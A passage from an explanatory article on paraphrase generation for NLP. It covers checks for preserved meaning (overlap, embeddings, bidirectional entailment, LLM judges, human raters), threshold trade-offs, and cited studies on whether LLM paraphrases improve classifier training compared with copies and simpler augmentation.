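| Style transfer | Tone and vocabulary | Target style | Changed attitude |
| DIPPER | Words and order in a passage | Two numerical settings | Drift in meaning at high settings |
| Prompted LLM paraphrase | Potentially everything | Written instructions | Added length, uniform style, subtle changes of fact |

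## How to check that the meaning survived

No program can determine with certainty whether two texts mean the same thing, so researchers combine several imperfect checks. They usually run the quick checks on every rewrite and reserve the slower ones, especially human review, for the rewrites that remain or a sample of them.

### Shared words and edit distance

The cheapest checks count words and need no trained model. One common measure divides the number of words that two texts share by the length of the shorter text:

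overlap(x, x′) = shared words / words in the shorter text

One measure is the cosine between the word counts of the original and those of the paraphrase. Another is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other.

All three fail on an example from *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019). "Flights from New York to Florida" means the same as "Flights to Florida from NYC", but not "Flights from Florida to New York".

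| Measure | Good rewrite: "Flights to Florida from NYC" | Bad rewrite: "Flights from Florida to New York" |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 4/5 = 0.80 | 6/6 = 1.00 |
| Cosine of word counts | 4/√30 = 0.73 | 6/6 = 1.00 |
| Edit distance in words | 5 | 4 |

Every measure puts the bad rewrite closer to the original.

PAWS is a dataset of 108,463 sentence pairs that share most of their words. The researchers used a program to swap words of the same type, such as two place names, and kept the results that a language model scored as natural. Most swaps changed the meaning, so the researchers added paraphrases from back-translation through German. Five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept the pairs on which at least four agreed.

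After training on an ordinary collection of duplicate questions, BERT correctly classified more than 90% of the pairs in that collection but only 33% of PAWS pairs from the same source. In the ordinary collection, 80% of the pairs with identical words were paraphrases, so BERT could do well there by relying on shared words. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training set raised its accuracy on PAWS to 85%.

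*Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) collected paraphrases with as few shared words as possible, which a minimum-overlap requirement would reject. Overlap and edit distance are still useful for measuring how much the wording changed. Nguyen (2026), in *VWEN*, uses edit distance to sort Vietnamese paraphrases into light and heavy rewordings.

### Sentence similarity

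A program can instead compute an embedding of each text and accept the rewrite if their similarity is at least a threshold τ. This catches rewrites that change the subject, but it is poor at detecting changes in meaning caused by word order.

Deng (2026), in *Computation Over Geometry*, tested 19 embedding models on PAWS pairs, matching the paraphrases and non-paraphrases for word overlap. The score was the AUC, the chance that a random paraphrase pair gets a higher similarity than a random non-paraphrase pair, so guessing would score 0.5. Most embedding models scored between 0.55 and 0.65, and the best scored 0.70. When Deng fed both sentences into a language model together and trained a simple classifier on its internal values, the AUC was 0.90 to 0.96 for most models above a billion parameters. An embedding model processes each sentence separately, so cosine similarity can only compare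 the two finished vectors.

Training an embedding model on PAWS improves its score on PAWS but not on other datasets. One model reached 0.93 on PAWS, while its score on duplicate questions fell from 0.83 to 0.69.

Small edits cause a similar problem. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) cites a long sentence announcing that more grant money "may be available". Changing "may" to "may very well" gave a similarity of 0.96, but negating one of the sentences gave 0.98. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists other small edits that change the meaning, such as moving an adjective to a different noun or swapping subject and object.

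Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a working system that compared rewritten instructions with the originals and flagged any that scored below 0.60 for similarity. The system approved all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. A higher threshold would not have separated the bad rewrites from the 15 faithful ones, because the bad ones scored from 0.83 to nearly 1 and the faithful ones from 0.87 to 0.99. The system did worst when "must" became "should" or a quantity changed.

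Frias's explanation is that people reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it faithfully by changing nearly everything. In these small test sets, a typical reversal and its original shared 72% of the distinct words found in either text, while a full restatement and its original shared 6%. Embeddings are still of some use for this purpose. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that had equally high overlap, the two best models had AUCs of 0.79 to 0.90.

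### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A natural language inference (NLI) model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second. If two texts mean the same, each entails the other, so the check accepts a rewrite when

P(x entails x′) ≥ τ and P(x′ entails x) ≥ τ.

Some rewrites of "The drug probably reduces relapses by 12% in patients from Leeds" show why entailment must be checked in both directions. The table gives the correct answers, which an NLI model may not produce.

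| Rewrite | Overlap | Original entails rewrite | Rewrite entails original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: "Taking the drug probably makes relapse 12% less common among patients from Leeds" | 0.64 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation: "The drug probably does not reduce relapses by 12% in patients from Leeds" | 0.91 | No | No |
| Named entity: "… in patients from Leicester" | 0.91 | No | No |
| Lost quantity: "The drug probably reduces relapses in patients from Leeds" | 1.00 | Yes | No |
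| Lost hedge: "The drug reduces relapses by 12% in patients from Leeds" | 1.00 | No | Yes |

A check in only one direction would accept either the rewrite that lost the quantity or the one that lost the hedge, depending on the direction. A filter against near-copies would remove all four bad rewrites, but only because they changed so few words. Changing 12% to 21% in the good rewrite makes it false, but the same filter would keep it because its overlap is 0.55. Comparing the numbers would catch the error.

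NLI models accept some paraphrases that change the meaning and reject some that preserve it. Nguyen used an NLI model to check 296,081 Vietnamese examples, most of them paraphrase pairs, for entailment in both directions, with a threshold of 0.80. About 30% failed, and the model had mislabelled about half of the pairs that failed in both directions.

The entailment check also accepted some clear errors. Several of Nguyen's paraphrase models tended to answer questions instead of rewording them. Given a question about what constraints a monarch faces, one wrote that monarchs have limited power. Between 60% and 68% of these answers from the models trained on one large dataset passed the check. Entailment is a relation between statements that can be true or false, so it isn't well defined for questions. Nguyen suggests also checking that the paraphrase of a question is still a question.

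*ALEE* (2026) instead uses entailment to confirm that an edit changed the meaning. It rejects an edited sentence if the two versions entail each other, or if the entailment probability in either direction is above 0.8.

How well an NLI model works can depend on who wrote the texts. The model Frias tried had an AUC of 0.83 on one set of instructions and 0.53 on a set from a separate writing session. The second set had only 40 rewrites, so the true AUC could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.71. Even so, testing such a check only on one's own examples is not enough reason to trust it.

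### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives both texts and a written question, such as whether they could replace each other in the same context. The question can be adapted to the task. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) reworded test problems and had an LLM check whether someone who saw only the new version would reach the same answer. Their instructions allow "half an hour" for "30 minutes" but not "72 hours" for "8 days". This tests only whether the rewrite preserves the label, which was sufficient for their purpose.

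LLM judges can look better than they are, because most of what they check is fine. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, studied a related task, in which the judge chooses the more acceptable of two sentences. On 348 English pairs, three LLMs agreed with the human majority 94% to 95% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But the human majority disagreed with the dataset's own label on only 19 pairs (5.5%), so a judge that approved every label would have scored about as well. The LLMs caught between 9% and 20% of these wrong labels, while a single person caught 47%. These percentages are rough because there were only 19 cases, but the same problem applies to rewrites, so a judge should be evaluated on the share of bad rewrites it catches.

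The choice of model also matters. When Deng asked for yes-or-no answers about PAWS pairs, Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters had AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99, but Llama 3 and Mistral scored about 0.61. A classifier trained on the internal values of Llama 3 and Mistral had reached about 0.90, so these models had computed the difference, but their answers did not reliably reflect it. All these models are small by current standards, and a leading LLM would presumably do better.

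### Human readers

Every automatic check is a substitute for human judgement, which is slow. The judgements that Zhang and colleagues collected for PAWS took about 24 seconds each. At that rate, having five people judge each of 1,250 pairs would take about 42 hours of work in total, so researchers usually have people read only a sample.

People also disagree about whether two sentences mean the same thing. Individual PAWS raters matched the majority 92% to 95% of the time. In one pair, the first question asked why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music, and the second swapped the centuries. Three of the five raters said the questions were not paraphrases.

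The choice of human readers also matters. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one LLM judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.61 with the experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. A claim that a check "agrees with humans" therefore means little if we don't know who the raters were.

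### A pipeline from July 2026

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, combined most of these checks. They wanted reworded versions of test questions, to see whether language models would answer them consistently. The questions came from two factual collections, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two mathematical ones, GSM8K and MATH-500. Each rewrite went through the following steps:

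1. **Writing.** GPT-4.1-mini rewrites the question under instructions not to change its meaning, intent or sentiment. The prompt also includes either a tip about structure, such as reordering the clauses, or a tone, such as formal or casual.
2. **Overlap.** A program keeps the rewrite only if its overlap with the original is below 0.8.
3. **LLM judge.** GPT-4.1-mini receives both versions and answers YES or NO. The prompt asks whether they make the same assumptions and whether the same answer would suit both.
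4. **Entailment.** An NLI model, BART-large-MNLI, must give a probability of at least 0.75 in each direction.

Five annotators then judged about 1,250 pairs, deciding whether the two questions "ask the exact same thing". They agreed with the pipeline on 92.4% of pairs from GSM8K, 94.6% from MATH-500, 96.9% from SimpleQA and 98.0% from TruthfulQA.

The overlap step only removes near-copies, such as "Flights to Florida from NYC", whose overlap is exactly 0.80. The other two checks have to catch changes in meaning, and they partly complement each other. For example, one of the structural tips is to switch between a question and a statement, a change that Nguyen's NLI model often missed. The LLM judge might catch it, because it is prompted to check whether both versions ask the same thing.

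An agreement of 92.4% sounds high, but the pipeline kept an average of 8.44 rewrites for each GSM8K question. If 7.6% of the rewrites are bad and the errors are independent, the chance that a question has at least one bad rewrite is

1 − 0.924^8.44 ≈ 0.49.

The real figure is probably lower, since errors tend to cluster on awkward questions. Bad rewrites at this rate hardly affect a model's average score, but they matter much more for a measure that requires the model to answer every version of a question correctly.

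Faghih and colleagues also tried adding a second judge and keeping only the rewrites that both judges accepted. Agreement with people on GSM8K rose to about 97.7%. The average number of rewrites per question fell to 7.30 with GPT-5 as the second judge and to 4.37 with GPT-5.4-mini. By the same calculation, the chance that a question has at least one bad rewrite is 16% with GPT-5 and 10% with GPT-5.4-mini.

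### When the writer is also the judge

In the basic pipeline, GPT-4.1-mini both writes the paraphrases and judges them. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) also used one small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, for both steps. If a model misreads "biweekly" as twice a week when the author meant every two weeks, it will probably make the same mistake when it judges the paraphrase.

GPT-4.1-mini was also one of the 13 models Faghih and colleagues tested. If a model rejects the rewrites it misinterprets, the remaining test will be easier for it and perhaps for similar models. Tang and Qu found this effect with their sentence pairs. Ten language models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on pairs that people accepted but an LLM judge flagged than on pairs that both accepted. Removing all the pairs the judge flagged raised the models' scores by 5.6 points.

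The usual remedy is to use different models to write and check the paraphrases. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used GPT-4.1 nano to write paraphrases, GPT-4o-mini to filter them and GPT-5-mini to check the ones that passed. GPT-5-mini rejected only 1% to 2% of those. The researchers had told GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins and eagles, and some of the texts criticized those animals, so they instructed GPT-5-mini to look for hedging that softened the criticism. They read the flagged paraphrases themselves and confirmed nine cases. However, all three models came from OpenAI and may share some mistakes, and no human checked the paraphrases that both judges had accepted.

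Thakur and colleagues repeated their experiment with different models writing the rewrites, validating them and grading the answers. The ranking of the tested models from most to least fragile barely changed, but the average share of problems on which some rewrite turned a right answer into a wrong one varied from 34% to 46%. Replacing only the model that wrote the rewrites changed this average by 1.7 percentage points, while replacing the validator and grader together changed it by almost ten. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than absolute failure rates.

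Swapping one model for another can't remove errors that all the models make. Deng found that models from different developers tended to be wrong about the same PAWS pairs, so human readers are still necessary. Thakur and colleagues did not measure how well their validator agreed with people.

### Choosing a threshold

Any check that gives a score needs a threshold, and raising it rejects more bad rewrites along with more good ones. Pinneri and Louizos measured this trade-off on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had already rated for similarity from 0 to 5. They counted a pair as good if its average rating was at least 4, which still allows minor differences. There were 338 good pairs and 1,041 bad ones. Their judge answered yes or no, and they accepted a yes only if the model gave it at least a certain probability. Their published rates give these counts:

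| Minimum probability | Good pairs accepted | Good pairs rejected | Bad pairs accepted | Good share of accepted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 193 | 145 | 108 | 64.1% |
| 0.80 | 116 | 222 | 44 | 72.5% |
| 0.95 | 49 | 289 | 10 | 83.1% |
| 0.98 | 22 | 316 | 2 | 91.7% |

Raising the cutoff from 0.50 to 0.98 removes 106 bad pairs but also 171 good ones. Losing those good pairs may be acceptable when it is easy to produce more rewrites.

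The last column also depends on what share of the candidates were good. At a threshold of 0.50, this judge accepted 57% of the good pairs and 10% of the bad ones. If 900 of 1,000 rewrites were good, it would accept about 514 good and 10 bad, so 98% of the accepted rewrites would be good. That estimate is optimistic, because an LLM's bad rewrites are usually subtler than the mismatched pairs in a benchmark, and the judge would probably accept more of them.

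Sentence similarity has the same trade-off. *SPARTA* (2025) compared thresholds on annotated pairs and chose 0.825 over 0.8 because it raised the share of true paraphrases among the accepted pairs from 65.5% to 67.1%. About a third of the accepted pairs were still not paraphrases. A threshold that works for one kind of text may fail for another. Frias found that the best threshold differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between pairs with high and low word overlap.

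### Which checks to use

Training data can tolerate some bad rewrites, because each is one example among thousands. How many depends on what the model is learning. One that is learning to paraphrase, for example, will learn the errors too. When Nguyen added the entailment filter and sorted the pairs by how much they changed, the share of successful heavy rewordings rose from 54% to 71%. For training data, a reasonable procedure is to:

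- remove near-copies by overlap
- compare names, numbers and dates automatically
- run one check on meaning, or on the label if only the label matters, with a moderate threshold
- read 100 random survivors (if none is bad, the true rate is probably below 3%).

None of these checks detects everything that a rewrite can pass on. Gisler and colleagues used a model that favoured dolphins to produce faithful paraphrases. After training on those paraphrases, another copy of that model named dolphins as its favourite animal up to 19 percentage points more often.

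A claim that a model failed needs stronger evidence, because it may rest on a single bad rewrite. Anyone making such a claim should:

- use a judge from a different developer than the writer, and not one of the models under test
- require entailment in both directions, and check that questions are still questions
- set a strict threshold, and say so, since it may leave mostly light rewordings
- have at least two people read every rewrite behind a reported failure, without seeing the model's answer
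- state who the readers were, what they had to decide and what share of rewrites they rejected
- compare that share with the failure rate, because if readers reject 8% of the rewrites, bad rewrites alone could explain a failure rate of 8%.

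## Adding rewrites to a classifier's training set

Each rewrite that passes the checks keeps the label of its source text and goes into the training set. The effect of the rewrites on the classifier is hard to measure because adding any text, even an exact copy, usually also lengthens training. Much of the improvement that researchers have credited to rewording may come from this extra training.

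An LLM can classify texts with no training for the task, but a small trained classifier costs much less to run and can process private data without sending it to a cloud service. For reasons like these, Xue (2025), in *Enhancing NLU with Paraphrasing in Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, used LLMs only to write paraphrases for the training set.

### Running a fair comparison

A developer who wants to try augmentation can proceed as follows:

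1. Set aside a test set, and a validation set for choosing settings, before rewriting anything. Otherwise a reworded test text may end up in the training set.
2. Choose the seeds, which are the labelled examples to rewrite. They can be all the training examples or only those from rare classes. (Some developers add rewrites that fooled an earlier version of the classifier, mainly to make it more robust.)
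3. Decide how many rewrites to make per seed. Cegin and colleagues found that fewer than five were generally enough for two of the three classifiers they trained in full, and that the best number fell as the number of seeds grew.
4. Produce the rewrites, then remove duplicates and bad rewrites.
5. Train one classifier with the rewrites and another without them, several times each, and compare their scores.

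The last step is the easiest to get wrong. During training, a program processes a small batch of texts, adjusts the classifier's parameters slightly, and moves on to the next batch. Each adjustment is a training step, and one pass through the whole training set is an epoch. Rounding up to a whole number of batches, the total is

training steps = epochs × ⌈number of texts / batch size⌉.

Researchers often fix the number of epochs, so doubling the training set also doubles the number of training steps. If the classifier trained on the originals alone had not finished learning, the one trained with rewrites can score higher just from the extra steps. The simplest way to check is to train a third classifier on the originals plus an exact copy of each. If the classifier trained with rewrites scores higher than this one, the new wording probably helped.

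### Early methods

Wei and Zou (2019), in *EDA*, proposed four random operations, which need only a synonym dictionary. For each new version of a sentence, the program picks one of them:

- **Synonym replacement** replaces n words with random synonyms, leaving out very common words such as "the".
- **Random insertion** takes a synonym of a random word and puts it anywhere in the sentence, n times.
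- **Random swap** exchanges two random words, n times.
- **Random deletion** removes each word with probability p.

A rate parameter α controls the amount of change. A sentence of l words gets n = αl changes, so an α of 0.1 means two changes in a sentence of 20 words. Random deletion instead removes each word with probability p = α. Only synonym replacement produces rewrites in the proper sense. In one example, the original sentence is "A sad, superior human comedy played out on the back roads of life." Synonym replacement turned "back roads" into "backward road", and random deletion left "A sad, superior human out on the roads of life".

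Wei and Zou tested EDA on five classification tasks with recurrent and convolutional networks, two older kinds of classifier. The table gives the average accuracy and the settings they recommend.

| Training examples | Accuracy without EDA | Accuracy with EDA | Recommended α | New versions per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 76.9% | 79.9% | 0.05 | 16 |
| 2,000 | 84.6% | 85.4% | 0.05 | 8 |
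| 5,000 | 86.9% | 87.8% | 0.1 | 4 |
| All available | 87.8% | 88.6% | 0.1 | 4 |

With EDA and half of the data, the classifiers reached 88.6% accuracy, slightly above their best result without EDA, which used all the data. All four operations helped when they changed only a small share of the words. Even the two that scramble or delete words did so, which was an early sign that the gain might not depend on good rewording.

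To check that the labels still fit, Wei and Zou ran the altered sentences through a trained classifier and plotted its internal values. The altered sentences lay close to their originals. This is weak evidence, because a classifier that fails to detect a missing "not" would also place them close together. AEDA, a simpler variant from 2021, avoids changing the label this way because it keeps every word and only inserts random punctuation marks.

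Back-translation can also make use of unlabelled text. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (2019) introduced a method called UDA, whose aim *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) describes as correct predictions on labelled examples and consistent predictions on unlabelled ones. In simplified form, training minimises

(error on labelled texts) + λ · D(p(y | x), p(y | x′)).

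Here x is an unlabelled text and x′ is its back-translation. The classifier gives each possible label y a probability, D measures how much the probabilities for x and x′ differ, and λ sets how much this difference counts. Training doesn't require the correct label of x, only that x and x′ share it. With 20 labelled film reviews and many unlabelled ones, UDA had an error rate of 4.20%, lower than that of the best earlier model, which was trained on 25,000 labelled reviews.

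The quality of the paraphrases may have mattered less than the consistency requirement. According to *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data* (2020), random word replacement did at least as well as back-translation on three collections of reviews. On a task with scientific texts, back-translation scored 7.5 F1 points below ordinary training on the labelled data, probably because the translation models had not been trained on scientific writing. Applying the consistency requirement to the labelled reviews alone still gave 20% to 48% of the full gain.

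Wei and Zou expected EDA to help less with pretrained models such as BERT, which have already learned from huge amounts of text. Longpre, Wang and DuBois (2020) confirmed this in *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?* They tried EDA and back-translation on six datasets with BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, and found no consistent improvement, even with little training data. A likely reason is that "film" and "movie" already appear in similar contexts many times in the pretraining text, so replacing one with the other adds little new information.

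### LLM paraphrases against cheaper methods

LLMs can produce far more varied paraphrases than EDA, so Longpre and colleagues' result left open whether adding LLM rewrites helps a classifier. Cegin and colleagues compared LLM and older versions of paraphrasing, word insertion and word replacement. They used GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 for the LLM versions and took the texts from six datasets of news, reviews and requests.

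The researchers used between 5 and 100 seeds per label and up to 15 new texts per seed. They fine-tuned three pretrained classifiers, or trained them further on the task, both in full and with QLoRA, a technique that uses less memory and trains only a small set of added parameters. Repeating each setting with different random choices brought the total to 267,300 fine-tunings.

Paraphrasing was the best LLM technique in 56% of cases. Insertion, in which BERT adds likely words at random places, was the best of the older techniques equally often. It might change "The plot is slow" to "The plot is very slow". This can add content, but in their own check the researchers found insertion as valid as word replacement.

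The researchers then compared these two winners. In each test they trained a classifier ten times with each method and looked for a statistically significant difference in accuracy. The table totals the results across the six datasets. The published counts appear to include every tie twice, so the ties are halved here, which brings each row to 228 tests.

| Classifier | Fine-tuning | Paraphrase better | No clear difference | Insertion better |
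|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Full | 101 | 119 | 8 |
| DistilBERT | Full | 90 | 128 | 10 |
| RoBERTa | Full | 51 | 152 | 25 |
| BERT | QLoRA | 70 | 95 | 63 |
| DistilBERT | QLoRA | 100 | 73 | 55 |
| RoBERTa | QLoRA | 49 | 107 | 72 |

With full fine-tuning, classifiers trained with added paraphrases seldom did worse than those trained without them, but usually did about the same. Paraphrases helped RoBERTa least, and RoBERTa was the most accurate of the three classifiers about 80% of the time. Switching to a better pretrained model may therefore be a simpler way to improve accuracy than paraphrasing the data for a worse one.

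With 5 to 20 seeds per label and full fine-tuning, paraphrases gave 2% to 11% higher accuracy than insertion in the cases where they were ahead. With 30 or more seeds, the advantage shrank to between 0.5% and 4%. Both methods lengthen training, so extra steps can't easily explain the difference. This is good evidence that new wording helps when a classifier has only a few examples of each label.

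With 100 seeds per label, LLM paraphrasing cost about $5 and insertion cost $0.30. With 20 seeds, paraphrasing would cost about $1, so the difference matters only with large datasets, where paraphrasing has little advantage.

Back-translation's high validity was of little use because about 80% of its output was duplicates. Fifteen attempts typically produced two or three different versions of a seed. Cegin and colleagues used only German as the intermediate language, which probably increased the duplication. LLM paraphrases did better than back-translation on nearly every dataset.

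### Unbalanced classes

In many real datasets, a few classes have most of the examples, which makes accuracy misleading. If a test set has 95 neutral comments and 5 that express grief, a classifier that labels every comment neutral is 95% accurate but detects none of the grief.

Macro F1 gives every class the same weight. For a class c, precision P_c is the share of texts placed in the class that belong there, and recall R_c is the share of texts belonging there that the classifier found. The F1 score combines the two, and macro F1 is the average over all K classes:

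F1_c = 2P_cR_c / (P_c + R_c)

macro F1 = (F1₁ + F1₂ + … + F1_K) / K

In the example, the neutral class has a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.97. Grief has an F1 of 0, which brings macro F1 down to 0.49.

Inoshita used this score to compare 11 augmentation methods on seven datasets. Each run started with 5,000 labelled texts, added about 5,000 more and trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The table gives averages over five runs for some of the methods. SST-2 contains film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and AG News contains news articles in four topics. Emo has six emotion classes, and GoEmotions contains online comments that people sorted by emotion, here into 13 or 28 classes.

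| Added texts | SST-2 | AG News | Emo | GoEmotions-13 | GoEmotions-28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.874 | 0.910 | 0.801 | 0.460 | 0.182 |
| EDA | 0.877 | 0.910 | 0.861 | 0.590 | 0.277 |
| AEDA (random punctuation) | 0.871 | 0.911 | 0.869 | 0.596 | 0.284 |
| Back-translation | 0.876 | 0.913 | 0.850 | 0.595 | 0.277 |
| Re-used real examples | 0.872 | 0.911 | 0.860 | 0.597 | 0.292 |
| LLM paraphrase | 0.879 | 0.909 | 0.823 | 0.557 | 0.237 |

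On SST-2, every method scored between 0.868 and 0.879, so the choice of method hardly matters there. On the three emotion datasets, every method in the table did better than no augmentation, and LLM paraphrasing helped least.

More elaborate LLM methods did no better on these datasets. One, which Inoshita and colleagues had introduced the year before, generates new texts for thinly covered parts of each class. *CIEGAD* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reported that this method consistently improved F1 on unbalanced data. In the later benchmark, it scored 0.521 on GoEmotions-13, better than no augmentation but well below random punctuation.

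### Rewording or repetition?

The re-used examples come from EmbSMOTE. This method takes the embeddings of two texts from the same class, picks a point between them, and returns the training text nearest to that point, so it produces no new text. Random punctuation adds no new words either. Yet these two methods scored highest on GoEmotions-13, so the gain of about 0.14 there didn't require any rewording.

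Extra training is the simplest explanation. Inoshita trained every classifier for three epochs with batches of 32 texts, so adding 5,000 texts to the original 5,000 increased the number of training steps from 471 (3 × 157) to 939 (3 × 313). Inoshita reports no baseline with an equal number of steps, but a rough check is possible because Inoshita also ran the EmbSMOTE method on smaller samples of GoEmotions-13.

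| Different texts available | Added texts | Training steps | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 re-used | 96 | 0.074 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 re-used | 189 | 0.184 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 re-used | 375 | 0.394 |
| 5,000 | None | 471 | 0.460 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 re-used | 939 | 0.597 |

Between the third and fourth rows, the number of different texts rises by 150% and the number of steps by 26%, and the score rises by 0.066. Between the last two rows, only the number of steps changes much, and the score rises by 0.137. The classifier without augmentation had apparently not finished learning. If so, training it for six epochs instead of three might have produced most of the gain with a few seconds of computing time. An easier task such as SST-2 needs fewer steps, which would explain why nothing helped there.

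Unfinished training could also reconcile this benchmark with the negative result of Longpre and colleagues, since DistilBERT is a pretrained model too. But it can't explain why LLM paraphrases did worse than re-used examples, because all the augmented classifiers trained for about the same number of steps. Inoshita's explanation is that a real example is sure to belong to its class, while an LLM's paraphrase of it may no longer belong. This is plausible for emotion labels, which often depend on small differences in tone.

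Even with a sample of only 500 texts, LLM paraphrases scored lower than re-used examples (0.047 against 0.074). This may not contradict Cegin and colleagues, who found paraphrases most useful with fewer texts per class than the average of 38 here (500 texts across 13 classes). Both scores are also so low, after fewer than 100 training steps, that they are little guide to how a properly trained classifier would do.

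### A comparison with plain copies

Radliński, Guściora and Kocoń (2025), in *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?*, did include exact copies as a baseline. They worked with GoEmotions and added texts only to its five rarest emotions, which had between 75 examples (grief) and 291 (embarrassment). These are the macro F1 scores for DistilBERT:

| Added to the five rarest emotions | All emotions | Five rarest |
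|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.458 | 0.174 |
| Copies, fivefold | 0.481 | 0.307 |
| Best LLM paraphrases | 0.484 | 0.307 |
| Best new texts by an LLM | 0.488 | 0.309 |
| Back-translation with DeepL | 0.494 | 0.387 |

Copies alone produced nearly two-thirds of the largest overall gain. They lengthen training and give the rare emotions more weight, so the classifier can no longer do well by ignoring those emotions. The researchers tested six LLM paraphrasing methods on two classifiers, and only three of the 12 results beat the fivefold copies. Back-translation beat the copies in seven cases out of ten.

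Back-translation did better here than in Cegin and colleagues' study, perhaps because Radliński and colleagues translated each comment through ten languages, including Finnish, Japanese and Turkish, which produces more variety than translating repeatedly through German. It may also have helped that DeepL, a commercial translation service, stayed close to the originals. Its versions had an average sentence similarity of 0.87 to the originals and were almost exactly the same length. The LLM paraphrases had a similarity of about 0.7 and were 24% to 41% longer.

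The researchers published one score per set-up, with no measure of how much it would vary if they repeated the training. In Inoshita's runs on similar data, the standard deviation was often 0.005 to 0.02, so a difference of 0.003 between copies and paraphrases could easily be chance. DeepL's lead of 0.08 over copies on the rare emotions is more convincing, although scores for such small classes vary more.

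### Training a paraphraser for variety

*Diversity-oriented Data Augmentation with Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable recent result for paraphrasing. Its system, DoAug, trains a small Llama model on 100,000 pairs of paraphrases, then on 50,000 comparisons that teach it to prefer the paraphrase whose embedding is farthest from the original's. DoAug also ranks the labelled examples by estimated importance for training, then discards the bottom third, keeps the middle third and paraphrases the top third.

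DoAug raised BERT's accuracy on 12 datasets by an average of 6.0 percentage points, or 10.52% relative to the original accuracy. People judged 95% of a sample of its paraphrases valid.

The comparison has a weakness similar to Inoshita's. Wang and colleagues started with samples of 1,200 texts and, for consistency, removed a third of them from the unaugmented baseline as well. By their ratios, the baseline had 800 texts and the augmented sets had 1,200, with the same number of epochs. The main comparison omits BERT trained on all 1,200 originals, which is what a developer would normally do. The effect is clearest on MNLI, a dataset that tests whether one sentence entails another. The baseline was right 42.8% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. Adding copies with random punctuation raised this to 57.2%.

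Wang and colleagues also tested DoAug with parts removed. The next table gives the average relative gain over the same baseline. The three rounded figures are calculated from their published accuracies.

| Training set | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Random examples, plus versions with random punctuation | 6.75% |
| Random examples, plus ordinary LLM paraphrases | 5.64% |
| Random examples, plus DoAug's paraphrases | 5.2% |
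| Selected examples, no paraphrases | 4.3% |
| Selected examples, plus paraphrases without the training for variety | 9.5% |
| Full DoAug | 10.52% |

With randomly chosen examples, DoAug's varied paraphrases did slightly worse than inserting random punctuation. Most of the system's lead came from choosing which examples to keep and paraphrase, a useful idea that has little to do with rewording. The measures to increase variety added about one percentage point.

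DoAug gained almost nothing on the easiest datasets. Its largest gains were on MNLI, on patients' descriptions of 25 kinds of symptom, and on chemical-protein relationships with 13 classes. These accuracies don't support Inoshita's view that the result is noise on easy tasks where scores are already near their maximum. A better explanation is that DoAug improved a small, undertrained baseline on hard tasks, which also fits Inoshita's own results.

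### When rewriting damages the data

Some fluent rewrites make the training set worse. LLM paraphrases tend towards a medium length. In Inoshita's benchmark, they were longer than the originals on datasets of short comments and shorter on datasets of news and encyclopedia texts. A classifier trained on them therefore learns partly from texts that differ in length from those it will classify. Methods that produced longer texts also tended to have lower macro F1, though the correlation was weak (−0.34) and may have other causes.

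A rewrite can also lose the words that justify the label. "Oh great, another delay" expresses annoyance, but a careful paraphrase such as "There has been a further delay" sounds neutral. In the symptom dataset, DoAug changed "My joints ache whenever it is cold" to describe trouble moving the joints, "causing discomfort". Wang and colleagues present the added detail as an advantage, but stiffness and pain can be different symptoms. EDA produced "My joints ache whenever it is common cold", a typical dictionary error in which the synonym matches the wrong sense of the word.

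The problem is worst when the label concerns the wording. CoLA is a collection of sentences that linguists marked as acceptable or unacceptable English. A translation program or an LLM will often correct a faulty sentence, and the corrected version then enters the training set still labeled unacceptable. EDA breaks good sentences, which stay labeled acceptable. Of the 12 simpler methods that Wang and colleagues tried, 11 lowered accuracy on CoLA, and back-translation lowered it most, from 74.6% to 70.4%.

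Paraphrasing can misplace the labels in slot labelling, the task of marking the words in a request that give particular details, such as a time or a place. Suppose the training example "Book a table at half past seven near the station" has labels on "half past seven" and "the station". In the paraphrase "Could you reserve somewhere by the station for 7:30?", both details have moved and the time is written differently, so the old labels point to the wrong words.

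Xue found that paraphrases helped classifiers recognise what users wanted but gave only limited gains in slot labelling, because the labels no longer lined up with the paraphrased words. Times and locations were affected most, while details from a short fixed list, such as a type of food or a price range, were affected less. A developer can reduce the problem by telling the LLM to copy these details exactly, finding them in the paraphrase and discarding any paraphrase where one is missing.

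### When to augment

Before adding anything, a developer should train the classifier on the original texts until its score on the validation set stops rising. The developer should then try adding exact copies, particularly of examples from rare classes. Rewrites are worth keeping only if they raise the score above both of these baselines by more than the usual variation between runs. The limits in the table are approximate because they come from a few English datasets and from classifiers with the size and design of BERT.

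| Labelled data | What to try |
|---|---|
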